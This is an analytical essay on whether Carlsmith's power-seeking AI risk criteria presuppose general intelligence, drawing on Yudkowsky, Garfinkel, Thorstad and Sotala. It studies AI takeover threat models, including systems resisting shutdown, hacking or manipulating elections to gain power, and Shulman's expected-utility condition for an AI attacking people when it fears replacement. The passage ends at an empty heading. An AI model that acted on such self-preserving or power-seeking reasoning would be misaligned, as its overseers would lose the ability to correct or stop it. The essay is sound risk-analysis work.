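# Do planning and strategic-awareness criteria for AI risk presuppose general intelligence?

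## The three criteria and the meanings of "general intelligence"

In writing on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), an APS system is an AI system with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Joseph Carlsmith coined the term in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Roughly, such a system is better than the best people at something that brings power, makes and carries out plans, and understands what it could do with power over people. Carlsmith argued that such systems might permanently take control of the future from humanity.

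Earlier arguments for the same worry often used the terms "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), "human-level AI" or "superintelligence". None of these terms appears in Carlsmith's premises, but his argument may still depend on the idea of general intelligence if only a generally intelligent system could meet the three criteria. Whether that is true affects how soon one should expect such systems and which ones deserve watching.

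### The three criteria

A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world when done very well. Carlsmith's examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. The definition requires little breadth, since "some set" could be very small. It requires more in performance, because the system has to be good enough to automate the tasks almost fully, though it may consist of many smaller systems working together. Carlsmith admits that the threshold is imprecise, partly because the tasks that bring power change with technology and society. He also set it low on purpose, so some systems above it might not pose much of a threat.

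Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans, in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. Carlsmith's standard example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. The traveller uses a model of which actions lead to which outcomes to choose actions whose outcomes score well by the traveller's own criteria. A system qualifies, whatever algorithm it uses, if it does something close enough to this that we can predict its behaviour by assuming it does exactly this. Its objectives can be short-term, it need not plan all the time, and it need not be able to modify itself or go on learning.

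Some game-playing programs meet this criterion. AlphaGo plans its moves in the board game Go, and MuZero learns its own model of a game, such as chess or an Atari game, and uses it to plan. Carlsmith also counts various self-driving cars. Thermostats and forest fires do not qualify. He leaves open whether AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, qualifies, because it follows complex strategies over long stretches of play but may not represent their distant consequences.

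A language model can write out a plan without planning. If GPT-3, a language model from 2020, is given an opening line that announces an excellent business plan and continues the text with one, that doesn't count as planning, because the model didn't produce the plan to achieve a goal. The example is somewhat dated, since developers now run language models as agents that pursue a task over many steps. In a 2025 essay, *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, Carlsmith judged that existing AI agents already satisfy many of the conditions on agency and motivation that he thinks typical power-seeking requires, but he still distinguished between a model being capable of planning and a planning process driving what it does.

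A planning system is strategically aware if the models it plans with are "broad, informed, and sophisticated enough" to represent, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining and keeping power over humans and the real-world environment. Carlsmith offers two test questions, one about what the system could do with extra computing power and the other about what would happen if it resisted being switched off. A strategically aware system could answer these about as well as a human can. AlphaGo and MuZero don't qualify because they model only the games they play. A self-driving car has a route map and short-range predictions of traffic, which Carlsmith thinks is also too little. A language model with an excellent understanding of politics would qualify only if it used that understanding to make its own plans. Of the terms in this definition, "broad" is the most likely to presuppose generality.

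Strategic awareness is easy to confuse with situational awareness, which is narrower. In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Hadshar (2023) restated the preconditions of Carlsmith's argument as capability, goal-directedness and situational awareness, and defined the last as a system's knowledge that it is an AI system and of whether it is in training or in use. A model might recognise that it is being tested and still have a poor idea of what control over a bank or a ministry would let it do.

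### The argument they serve

The criteria do different jobs. Carlsmith, in *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, a talk from March 2022, described advanced capability as a way of saying that a system is powerful enough to be dangerous if it goes wrong. Planning and strategic awareness are there to explain why it would seek power in the first place. The argument itself has six premises, each of which assumes the ones before it:

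1. By 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build APS systems.
2. People will have strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that sometimes would but look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Some deployed APS systems will run into situations where they do seek power in unintended ways, and will together cause something like a trillion dollars of damage or more.
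5. This power-seeking will grow until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith is concerned with power-seeking that comes from a fault in the system's objectives, which he calls misalignment and distinguishes from incompetence. An employee who gives a bad presentation is incompetent, whereas one who cleverly steals from the company is competent but has the wrong objectives. Carlsmith first estimated the probability that all six of his premises are true at about 5%, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%.

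Planning is connected to power-seeking by the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that certain things help with nearly any goal. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, names Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, who wrote about it in 2008 and 2012, as its most prominent advocates. A robot cannot fetch coffee or make paperclips after someone has switched it off, and money, information and computing power are useful for either task. So an observer can predict some of an agent's instrumental goals without knowing its final goals, and most of those instrumental goals are forms of power. The prediction only works for an agent that can recognize how these things would help it. More computing power might well help AlphaGo win, but its model of the world contains no computers, so it cannot plan to acquire one.

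Philosophers dispute how much the instrumental convergence thesis shows. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that power would be useful to many agents from the claim that they will pursue it. Most people could use more money, but few would rob a bank even if they were sure of getting away with it, because they care about other things too. Thorstad finds that the leading arguments fail to show that AI agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree. Tarsney defends part of the thesis and thinks it is most predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. Carlsmith always treated it as an empirical claim with possible exceptions, such as an AI that runs an electricity grid and schemes to favour one town but never considers plans that involve gaining power. In the 2025 essay he conceded that he had earlier left the idea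 too vague, because having some incentive to seek power is not enough to make an agent seek it, and the outcome depends on how the agent weighs all its options and motives together.

### Why Carlsmith avoided "AGI"

Carlsmith did not build the argument on AGI because he thought a system could be very dangerous without being AGI. His examples include a system that is highly skilled at hacking into computers and copying itself, and one that can manipulate people well enough to swing an election.

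Carlsmith was also dissatisfied with the term "AGI". Some people use it for human-level AI, which is itself unclear. That can mean a single system that is in some overall sense as intelligent as a person, a single system that can do whatever a given human can do (whether an average human or the best one is unclear), or an economy in which unaided machines do roughly every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others use "AGI" for a human-like ability to learn, or for a particular way of building systems. Carlsmith remarked that it sometimes means little more than "the big AI thing".

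The most important distinction here is between performing tasks and learning them. Carlsmith complained that the usual contrast between AGI and "narrow AI" conflates the two. An office program might do a thousand jobs well because its makers trained it on each of them, but be unable to learn another. A second program might be able to do almost nothing at first, but learn any of those jobs within a week. Someone who judges generality by the number of jobs a program can already do will call the first more general, while someone who judges it by the ability to learn will choose the second.

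Published definitions divide along the same line. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) separates "task-breadth" definitions, on which an AGI can perform any intellectual task that a human can, from "task-transfer" definitions, on which it can learn any such task given a reasonable amount of experience. (Two other families of definitions list capabilities or propose a single mechanism that would unify them.) Yudkowsky's page *Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) belongs with the task-transfer definitions. It observes that a bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, but a human can look at both and imagine a dam with a honeycomb structure. François Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence, discussed in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), also focuses on learning, measuring how efficiently a system acquires skills.

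Some accounts of general intelligence focus on what a system can do. OpenAI's founding charter refers to systems that can do most economically valuable work. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) has graders score a system on ten broad abilities, including general knowledge, each worth 10% of the total. It distinguishes AGI from "Replacement AI", which would do almost all tasks, including physical ones, so well and cheaply that human labour became obsolete.

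One of the proposals collected in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) divides performance into generality, or how the tasks an agent can solve are distributed, and capability, or how difficult a task it can manage on average. In those terms, Carlsmith's advanced capability criterion requires a system to manage very difficult tasks but requires very little generality. None of his criteria mentions learning. Only strategic awareness mentions breadth, and it refers to the breadth of the system's model of the world, not the number of tasks the system does well.

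### Yudkowsky's "big-picture strategic awareness"

Strategic awareness closely resembles an earlier concept that Carlsmith points readers to, "big-picture strategic awareness". It comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was among the first to write at length about getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend. According to *Big-picture strategic awareness*, an entry on Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky explained such concepts, an agent with this property understands that it is an AI, that it runs on a computer, that its programmers are agents whose behaviour it can model, and that the complicated world around it is relevant to its goals. In the standard example, a system that does not know it has an off-switch will not try to keep people away from it. Once the system understands that being off would keep it from its goals, it has a reason to try, so its makers would need to have solved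 the problem of safe shutdown by then.

Yudkowsky's list is mostly about the machine's own circumstances, and much of it would now count as situational awareness, whereas Carlsmith's definition is about the effects of power.

Arbital lists three ways a system could gain such an understanding: its programmers might teach it the relevant facts, it might be general enough to learn them unaided, or it might be so good at improving itself that it becomes general enough. All but the first involve generality. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* lists strategic awareness and general intelligence as separate properties that make an AI worth worrying about, with general intelligence as the most obvious way to acquire many of the others. The same page considers an AI that escapes from its computer by making the memory hardware imitate a mobile phone signal. Planning of that sort, which combines several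 fields of knowledge, "probably requires generality". A very rough grasp of the big picture might come earlier.

### Meaning, causation and evidence

Carlsmith's argument could "require" general intelligence in more than one sense. The requirement might come from the meaning of the criteria, the way people build AI systems, or the evidence for his probabilities.

The criteria require general intelligence by meaning if their definitions entail it, as "bachelor" entails "unmarried". If predicting the consequences of resisting shutdown about as well as a person can simply amounts to competence in psychology, law, engineering and many other fields, then a strategically aware system with narrow competence would be a contradiction in terms. *investigating the role of agency in ai x risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar inference between two of Carlsmith's own criteria.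 It assumes that a system which beats the best humans at military, business and political strategy could accurately model power, and would therefore have strategic awareness. One coherent description of a system that meets the definitions but lacks general intelligence is enough to refute a claim of entailment, even if nobody could ever build that system.

A causal connection is weaker. If the connection is causal, the definitions allow a specialised APS system, one that does well at one or a few kinds of task and poorly at most others, but no workable method of building AI produces one. Imagine a company that wants a system only for negotiating contracts. It trains the system on an enormous quantity of internet text, because that is the method that works. The system learns a great deal about power and politics from the text, along with chemistry, programming and cooking. Carlsmith noted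 that training on large bodies of internet text seems ill-suited to limiting what a system understands about its strategic position. He also thought that the most efficient way to automate many tasks might be to train agents with a broad understanding of the world and then tune them to particular jobs. This connection depends on the techniques available at the time, and it would no longer hold if developers had a practical way to train good negotiators on narrow data. Establishing whether it holds requires looking at what developers can build, because imagined examples cannot settle the question.

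The evidential route runs through the forecasts. Carlsmith gave a probability of about 65% that APS systems would become possible and affordable before 2070. The figures he set beside it were all about something else:

- A model by Ajeya Cotra, also of Open Philanthropy, put more than 65% on "transformative AI" by 2070.
- Users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a median date of 2038 for the first publicly known AGI, and a median of 54% for machines matching human intelligence by 2040.
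- Experts in a 2017 survey gave a median of more than 30% or more than 50%, depending on the wording of the question, to machines beating human workers at every task by 2066.

Carlsmith warned against putting much weight on the survey numbers. None of these forecasts is about a system that excels at a few dangerous things and is poor at the rest, and they do not all describe the same thing. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes much of the apparent disagreement about AGI dates to differences in definition. Borrowing a probability for APS systems from AGI forecasts does not require the two concepts to be connected in meaning or causation. Someone could be convinced that specialised APS systems are conceivable and that engineers will be able to build them, and still have only AGI forecasts to use.

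## The view that the criteria presuppose general intelligence

The strongest case that Carlsmith's criteria require general intelligence by their very meaning rests on strategic awareness. A single skill can satisfy advanced capability, and AlphaGo plans with a model of nothing but a board. But power over people touches on nearly everything people do, so a system that understands it might have to understand nearly everything. The argument runs like this:

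1. A strategically aware system plans with a model that represents different forms of power over people about as well as a human could.
2. Such a model has to cover people, institutions, computers, money and much else, and the list has no obvious end.
3. A system that can use so much knowledge in its plans is competent, or could soon become competent, at a very wide range of tasks.
4. Competence of that kind is general intelligence.

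Carlsmith published the opening claim as part of a definition. The researcher Ben Garfinkel came close to making the claim about range of knowledge in his answers to Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, a form for reviewers of Carlsmith's report. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) expressed mathematically the idea that intelligence is competence across many settings. The argument as a whole is a reconstruction, including the step from knowledge to competence, which someone would have to add to reach the conclusion.

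### The wording of the definition

Carlsmith gives a short and a full version of the awareness criterion. The short version, in the first premise of his argument, requires the system's models to represent the results of gaining and keeping power with reasonable accuracy. The full definition adds that the models are broad, informed and sophisticated enough to do this, and it refers to "different forms of power". A system that understands a single source of power, such as control of a company's bank account, might meet the short version but seemingly not the full one. The word "broad" is deliberate, because Carlsmith later describes an APS system as planning with "a broad-scope world model" when he explains why such a system would find it hard to overlook the uses of power.

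Still, how broad the model must be to count as "broad enough" depends on what it takes to answer questions about extra computing power or resisting shutdown about as well as humans can, and Carlsmith does not say which humans. He had noticed the same problem with the term "human-level AI". An office worker asked about extra computing power might answer that the program would run faster, which takes hardly any knowledge. An AI engineer would talk about running more copies, searching more options and training a successor, which takes a lot of knowledge about one field.

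Two reviewers of the report asked for clarification: Thorstad about the scope that strategic awareness requires, and Eli Lifland about what it is. Carlsmith's remark that strategic awareness "comes in degrees" is the closest thing to an answer in the report. It weakens the case for an entailment, since a system with a modest degree of awareness might need only a modest range of knowledge. But the definition could still require the human standard even if there are many degrees below it. A dog, for example, has some grasp of who controls the food, but nobody would call it strategically aware in Carlsmith's sense.

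### How far knowledge of power extends

To predict what would happen if a hospital's appointment system tried to stop the staff from turning it off, one would have to know who would notice and how soon, who has the authority to cut the power, whether a copy is running somewhere else, and whether the manager would call the supplier or the police. Whether she calls the police depends in turn on what she thinks has happened, what the hospital's insurers expect of her, and how the story would look in a newspaper. Carlsmith's examples of how an AI system might seek power are just as varied, and include hacking, acquiring money, impersonating people, manipulating politics, weakening institutions, and taking over factories or laboratories. A model of "different forms of power" has to cover a fair number of these.

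Summarising the argument of Carlsmith's report, Garfinkel wrote that planning is often most useful when the planner's simulations accurately reflect many aspects of the world, including how people form beliefs and how they die. He added that developers may have little fine control over which aspects a system ends up representing. For example, it may be quite hard to build an autonomous weapon that predicts all the most relevant effects of its actions but cannot predict that killing its overseer would prevent the overseer from shutting it down. Carlsmith replied that this was basically in line with what he had meant. In the report, he also wrote that a sophisticated system might infer strategically important facts from a source its makers thought harmless.

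These points are about engineering, and they support at most a causal connection. A weapon that understands battlefields with no concept of its own off-switch may be hard to build, but it is easy to describe. The reconstruction also includes the stronger claim that knowledge of power has no boundary at all, which is only partly right. The subject has no sharp boundary, but that doesn't mean it includes everything. A taxi driver's knowledge of a city has no sharp boundary either, since football matches and burst pipes affect the traffic, yet the driver can still be ignorant of most things. The hospital system needs a much wider knowledge of human behaviour, organisations and technology than any game-playing program has, but it could do without many other subjects, such as organic chemistry and medieval poetry.

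Carlsmith warns against assuming that machines need whatever people use for a task, and he thinks such assumptions have quite a poor track record. People might have expected automated driving to take a lot of big-picture understanding, for instance, but the self-driving cars of 2021 had little of it. A system might similarly meet the standard for strategic awareness without knowing all this. The warning has less force here, though, because engineers can find an unexpected way to perform a task like driving, whereas strategic awareness consists of having a good enough model. Carlsmith does accept anything so close to having such a model that the difference would never affect a prediction, but a program that had only memorised replies to his two test questions would fail that condition once its circumstances changed.

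The warning leaves open how a system acquires its knowledge. People learn about banks and ministries because they can learn about almost anything. Carlsmith's definitions also allow for a machine that gets the same knowledge from one long course of training and can't learn anything afterwards. If general intelligence is defined as the ability to learn, such a machine would have strategic awareness without general intelligence.

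### Whether success in one world is success in many

To say that wide competence is general intelligence, one needs some account of "wide". Legg and Hutter offer an exact one. Their informal definition is that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In their framework an agent and an environment take turns: the environment supplies an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and earns a dollar if it is right. Because the rewards come from the environment, the environment also fixes what the agent's goal is. The agent's universal intelligence is

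$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $\pi$ is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action, or a probability for each possible action.
- $\mu$ is an environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle model and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
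- $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, a number from 0 to 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference machine.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight that the environment gets. Every additional bit of complexity halves it, so simple environments count for much more than complicated ones.
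- $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the agent's score, the sum of its weighted rewards over every environment in $E$.

Nobody can work out a score exactly, because $K$ is not computable and people can only approximate it.

Legg and Hutter apply the formula to Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Deep Blue's expected reward is very high in chess and low in every other environment. The formula gives chess little weight because it is complicated, so Deep Blue's score is very low. A crude learning program scores higher. It keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations, takes the best-looking action nine times out of ten and acts at random the rest of the time. It would presumably be very bad at chess, but it can exploit simple regularities in a vast number of environments.

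Taken literally, the formula treats the real world as one more environment, so extreme success there adds only one term to the sum. If an environment took 1,000 bits to describe, which is probably far too few for the human world, its weight would be less than one part in $10^{300}$. An environment that took ten bits would have a weight of about one part in a thousand. A system that governed the Earth but earned no reward in any other environment would therefore score far below a program that was passably good at one trivial game. On this measure, a system can have great power and almost no general intelligence, so the formula does not support the idea that one requires the other.

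A defender of the view can fairly reply that success at gaining power looks like success in many environments. Each environment in the formula includes a goal, so the same world with a different goal is a different environment, and anyone who tries to gain power has many subordinate goals, such as raising money, winning allies and getting into a computer. Carlsmith even defines power, roughly, as whatever helps many kinds of agent with many kinds of goal. But the environments with these subordinate goals all contain the same people, institutions and physical laws, and someone who does well in them may do badly in the rest of $E$. A person can also hold power without being able to use it for every purpose it could serve. Someone who inherits a shipping company, for example, has something useful for many ends, including many that she would have no idea how to pursue.

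The defender does better to drop the formula and define "general" as competent at the tasks people care about in the real world. That is closer to how most people use the word, but the defender then has to justify the step from knowledge to competence without the mathematics.

### Capability and awareness in one clause

That step would be easier if understanding power and being able to get it were a single property, and Garfinkel proposed a definition that nearly makes them one. He thought "APS system" was a much better concept than "AGI", but he found its three components inelegant and suggested merging capability with awareness. In his version, an APS system can accurately predict that certain actions would probably give it very significant and lasting power over its users. He considered this roughly equivalent to the original, because it implies planning, awareness and enough capability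 to obtain a worrying amount of power. It presumably implies capability because the prediction is about actions the system itself can take. For example, knowing that a brilliant speech would win an election doesn't help a candidate who can't give one.

Carlsmith raised two objections in reply. First, he had meant "advanced" by the standards of today's world, so a system could qualify even if everyone else had improved their defences by the time it appeared and it could no longer gain much. Second, the merged definition would, strictly speaking, include systems he wanted to exclude, such as oracles, which can generate plans but do not use their planning abilities to pursue objectives.

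Both objections separate knowing about power from acquiring it, though neither is about breadth. An oracle could describe a perfect coup and never attempt one. A system that would have been formidable in 2021 could be intelligent enough to understand exactly why it no longer is.

Garfinkel's version also requires less range than Carlsmith's full definition, which refers to "different forms of power". A single dependable route to lasting power satisfies Garfinkel's version, so a system that could foresee only how to take over its users' accounts and lock them out for good might qualify. Merging the criteria ties knowledge to ability more tightly but reduces how much of either a system must have, so it gives little support to the view that the criteria presuppose general intelligence.

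### Carlsmith's concessions

Carlsmith addressed generality directly in a reply to another reviewer. Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, expected that people would have plenty of capable narrow AI systems, including for cyber defence, to help keep a misaligned APS system in check. Carlsmith replied that APS systems might well be better than "narrow, non-APS AI systems" at the tasks that bring power, because they can make sophisticated plans and understand what is going on. He added that generality isn't strictly part of the definition of an APS system. The word "strictly" and the pairing of "narrow" with "non-APS" may be only weak evidence that he thought the criteria presuppose generality, since he was answering a point about narrow systems and may simply have picked up the reviewer's word.

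Before setting out his six premises, Carlsmith describes a background picture in which building agents much more intelligent than people is dangerous. He uses "intelligence" to mean a loose cluster of abilities that includes planning, learning, communicating, remembering, imagining and cooperating. As a comparison, he notes that the fate of chimpanzees is in human hands and that some people attribute this to the difference in intelligence. In a footnote, he allows that the picture may need "fuller automation of human cognitive abilities" than his capability criterion implies.

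The footnote concerns the picture, not the six premises, and Carlsmith calls the chimpanzee comparison suggestive but far from airtight. But humans did not come to dominate other species through one outstanding skill. A reader who accepted the premises because of that comparison has reason to check whether they still seem plausible for a system that is brilliant at hacking and poor at most other things.

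In another note, Carlsmith says that if he had to be more precise about the capability threshold, he would favour the economy-wide meaning of "human-level AI", on which unaided machines outperform human workers at roughly every task. He says in the same sentence that he doesn't think the threats require so much, which counts against reading the threshold as a sign that he had general intelligence in mind all along. The threshold also describes what machines can do collectively, so an economy with thousands of specialised programs could meet it without containing a single system of broad ability.

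Carlsmith makes his most damaging concession at the end of his discussion of power-seeking. He relies on predictions that a system will, by default, seek power if it would be pursuing faulty objectives in some circumstance, if power would promote those objectives there, and if the system's models put it in a position to recognise this. He tried to build the validity of such predictions into his definitions of planning and awareness. But he admits that the predictions may fail for weak or loose versions of the two concepts, and that it is possible to confuse weaker and stronger versions at different points in the reasoning.

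This can become a dilemma for anyone who thinks the argument doesn't require general intelligence. Suppose a scheduling assistant's model includes the fact that it gets nothing done while it is off, but nothing about backups, passwords or the people who would investigate. Such an assistant needs little breadth, and developers could probably build one fairly soon, so if it counts as strategically aware, part of Carlsmith's first premise is easy to grant. But it would miss most opportunities to gain power, so the predictions in the later premises would hardly apply to it. If its model were improved until it could spot such opportunities wherever they arose, the predictions would apply, but the assistant would then know about as much of human affairs as a capable adult. Someone who accepts the first premise with the ignorant assistant in mind, and the third and fourth with the well-informed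 one in mind, has accepted premises about different kinds of system.

The dilemma leaves out systems that know a great deal about one source of power. Carlsmith's prediction applies to one circumstance at a time, and it requires only that the system's model represent the advantage available there. A program that thoroughly understood cloud-computing accounts and the people who pay for them could meet that condition whenever it had a chance to get more computing power, yet miss every chance to influence an election. It might not be strategically aware under the full definition, but the reasoning about incentives would still apply to it. This suggests that the word "broad" requires more than this part of the argument needs. How far such a program could get against people trying to stop it is a separate question.

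Carlsmith can also reply that he never offered his capability threshold as a sufficient condition for danger. He wrote that he was erring on the side of "necessary" and that he had yet to hear of a good threshold that was both necessary and sufficient. So it is no objection to the definition that some narrow APS systems would be harmless. But if a system can meet the criteria and be harmless, the dangerous systems must have some further property, and that property might be generality. If only systems with a wide range of skills could take power-seeking as far as the permanent disempowerment of humanity, the argument that uses the definition would depend on general intelligence even though the definition did not.

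### Knowing about power and being able to get it

The remaining step is from broad knowledge to broad competence, and counterexamples are easy to find. A historian can know in detail how military coups succeed and be unable to command a platoon. Carlsmith mentions a great hacker but poor writer who tries to gain power through journalism. Such a person is less threatening than one who uses their hacking skills, but may fully understand the influence that a famous journalist has.

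Garfinkel describes a couch potato who spends most of the time at home playing video games. This person plans, for instance by considering a trip to the gym and deciding against it, and surely counts as strategically aware. Carlsmith agrees, but points out that most couch potatoes would do a few jumping jacks for a billion dollars, so their lack of ambition partly reflects how hard power usually is to get. He also thinks it is harder to build something equally unthreatening that far outperforms people at science, strategy or hacking.

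An agent may also know how to get power and be able to get it, but not want to do what that would take, like Thorstad's people who could use more money but would not rob a bank. Broad knowledge might even make some failures less likely. Researchers trained one simple agent to open chests with keys, and in an environment full of keys it collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad thinks a system trained on text from nearly all areas of human knowledge is less likely to make this kind of mistake, and notes that any current language model can explain why it is one. If strategic awareness requires wide knowledge, then the failures of very simple agents are weaker evidence about APS systems than they first seem. Against this kind of argument, Carlsmith holds that a system can understand what people want and still not pursue it. He thinks developers will need systems to have this understanding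 anyway to make them more capable, whatever the systems' objectives are.

If general intelligence is defined as the ability to learn, the historian, the hacker and the couch potato are not counterexamples to the view that strategic awareness requires general intelligence. All three are people who can learn, so they have general intelligence in this sense. The historian, for example, cannot command a platoon today but could enrol at a military academy.

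A better counterexample has to be a machine that cannot learn. One would be a hypothetical program that breaks into computer networks better than any human expert. Its developers trained its model of the world on an enormous amount of text and then froze it. When it plans, it uses forecasts of how a bank or ministry would react to an intrusion, what extra computing power would allow and what would happen if it resisted shutdown. Its only outputs are commands to a network. It cannot manage a warehouse, teach a class or design a bridge, and it cannot learn to. Nothing in this description seems contradictory, and the program meets all three of Carlsmith's criteria. It therefore counts against the claim that the criteria entail general intelligence, even if developers have no practical way to build it.

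A defender of the view can still say that forecasting is itself a task. A program that predicts the behaviour of banks, ministries, engineers and crowds about as well as people do is competent at prediction over a wide area, even if it can act on its predictions in only one way. Legg and Hutter raise a similar issue about a 1921 definition of intelligence as the capacity for knowledge and the knowledge possessed. They ask whether a library would then be intelligent, and require that an agent be able to use what it knows. They also suggest that information which cannot serve a number of purposes is only data. The network program's knowledge serves one kind of purpose, breaking into networks, but has many uses within it, from choosing a target to anticipating an investigation.

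Carlsmith's full definition requires breadth in what a system can predict about people and the things they control. Whether that amounts to general intelligence depends on how much weight a measure of general intelligence gives to prediction. *A Definition of AGI* assigns general knowledge a tenth of the total score, so by its measure the network program could be strategically aware and still be far from AGI.

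## The view that a specialised planner can be dangerous

Carlsmith thinks specialisation makes a planning system safer but does not make it safe. He says developers could help keep APS systems under control by limiting their abilities as well as by shaping their objectives. People can more easily predict and correct the behaviour of a less capable system, and such a system has more reason to cooperate because it would find power harder to gain, keep and use. One way to limit a system is to make it as specialised as possible. An economy could automate a thousand tasks with a thousand separate systems, although arguments about AI risk often assume a single machine that can do, or learn to do, almost any task.

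Even so, he writes, specialised APS systems "can be very dangerous". His four examples are a system that hacks computers and copies itself, one that manipulates elections, one skilled in science that designs a new virus, and one that controls automated weapons and uses them. The first two were also part of his reason for avoiding the term "AGI".

On Open Philanthropy's review form, Carlsmith remarked to Aschenbrenner that generality isn't strictly part of the definition of an APS system, and referred him to this passage. He therefore seems to have meant the remark literally. In the passage, he also stipulates that the specialised systems still plan and are strategically aware, so he assumes that a specialised system can have both properties.

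### A scientist with no other skills

In the same passage, Carlsmith imagines an APS system that is skilled at one kind of scientific research but not at hacking, persuasion, investing or military strategy. He concedes that it seems "much less dangerous" than a more general system, and about as useful for curing cancer.

This concession is consistent with the example of the virus, because it only compares specialised systems with general ones. A system that can design a virus may still be very dangerous, even if it is less dangerous than one that can also persuade a laboratory to make it. Carlsmith was proposing specialisation as a safety measure, which would be pointless if specialised systems were as dangerous as general ones.

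The concession does show that his four examples work in different ways. Hacking and persuasion can get a system things that nobody has given it. Scientific skill and control of weapons are dangerous mainly in a system that already has a laboratory, an arsenal, or people who will act for it. Carlsmith told Aschenbrenner that building a biological weapon need not take much of the world's computing power but does take access to infrastructure. A trusting researcher might make whatever the system designed without knowing what it was, but a suspicious one would have to be persuaded, which this system cannot do.

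A released virus would also bring the system little power by itself. It might kill the people who could switch the system off, but it might equally kill the ones who keep the electricity running. So the concession does most damage to the reply where Carlsmith's argument needs a system to gain power and keep it. It does less damage if the question is whether a specialised system could kill a great many people, and it hardly affects the example of the hacker, who can get into places without an invitation. (Research into AI is a special case, since a system that could improve itself might not stay specialised.)

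### What a single ability could do

Kaj Sotala developed a similar idea in more detail. Sotala's 2018 book chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, set out many separate routes to disaster, any one of which would be enough. Much earlier writing had relied on a single route, in which an AGI becomes superintelligent and then takes over the world. In a summary of the chapter, *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018), Sotala considered an AGI with only the abilities needed for a takeover. Such an AGI might be unimpressive at everything else, and people watching for superintelligence might miss it.

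Sotala calls such abilities "crucial capabilities" and concentrates on social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare, while assuming there are others. Sotala can also use this idea to answer the objection that "superintelligence" makes no sense because intelligence has no single scale. An AI would only have to be ahead on the dimensions that matter for doing harm.

According to Sotala (2024), in *Rozłączne scenariusze katastrofalnego ryzyka SI*, the chapter's Polish translation, one ability is enough to make an AI dangerous if it can overcome the defences that exist at the time. The same skill at biological attack might be manageable with good biological defences but catastrophic with poor ones. The skill does not have to be superhuman, since anyone with authority over a large nuclear arsenal could start a world war with ordinary human intelligence.

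The harm Sotala has in mind is smaller than Carlsmith's. Sotala distinguishes two kinds of advantage:

- **A decisive strategic advantage**, a term from Bostrom, is enough to achieve complete domination of the world.
- **A major strategic advantage** is enough to pose a catastrophic risk, which means serious damage to human well-being worldwide and ten million or more deaths.

An AI that destroyed itself along with most of humanity would have had only a major advantage. The chapter presents single abilities mainly as a route to a major advantage, so it mostly supports the claim that a specialist could cause a catastrophe. It has less bearing on whether a specialist could keep control afterwards. However, Sotala adds that a catastrophe might weaken institutions so much that the next AI failure would be worse.

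In one scenario in the summary, Google starts following the advice of a strategic adviser AI, becomes too powerful for society to stop, and ends up as the world's dominant power, with the AI effectively in charge. The AI needs crucial capabilities but not the whole range of human skills, because Google has the staff and money to do the rest.

Sotala's chapter only partly supports this view, because most of its scenarios are about AGI. Sotala leaves aside the usual risks of narrow AI, such as unemployment, but notes that crucial capabilities could emerge anywhere on the path from near-term narrow systems to superintelligence. This leaves open whether a narrow system with such a capability would also have the plans and understanding to use it against people.

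The historical evidence also varies considerably between the abilities. Sotala cites the WannaCry worm, which infected more than 230,000 computers in over 150 countries in 2017 and disrupted health care, and an attack on the Ukrainian electricity grid that cut off about half the homes in a region of 1.3 million people. Humans launched both attacks, so disruption on this scale does not require superhuman skill. But Sotala also says that no recorded cyberattack had directly caused a death, which is far short of ten million deaths. Biological weapons come closer. The Soviet Union could produce about 90 to 100 tonnes of modified smallpox virus a year, though it had a state's laboratories, factories and staff.

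Whether a specialist would attack at all depends on what it stands to lose. Sotala uses a simple model by Carl Shulman, in which a rational AI turns on people if

$$P\,U_S + (1-P)\,U_F > U_C$$

Here $P$ is the AI's estimate of its chance of success, and $U_S$, $U_F$ and $U_C$ are how well it expects its goals to fare if it attacks and succeeds, attacks and fails, or goes on cooperating. As long as success is better than failure, this is the same as

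$$P > \frac{U_C - U_F}{U_S - U_F}$$

Suppose success is worth 100 to the AI, failure 0 and cooperation 60. It will attack only if it thinks its chance of success is above 60%. A specialist with obvious weaknesses probably would not think so. If it expects its developers to replace it next month, cooperation might be worth only 5, and a 6% chance would be enough. Carlsmith's point that weaker systems have more reason to cooperate therefore holds only while they have something to gain from cooperating. In another of Sotala's scenarios, many AI systems with limited abilities each fear that a stronger rival will get ahead. They attack early, with poor odds, and do catastrophic damage before people contain them.

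### A specialised cyber agent

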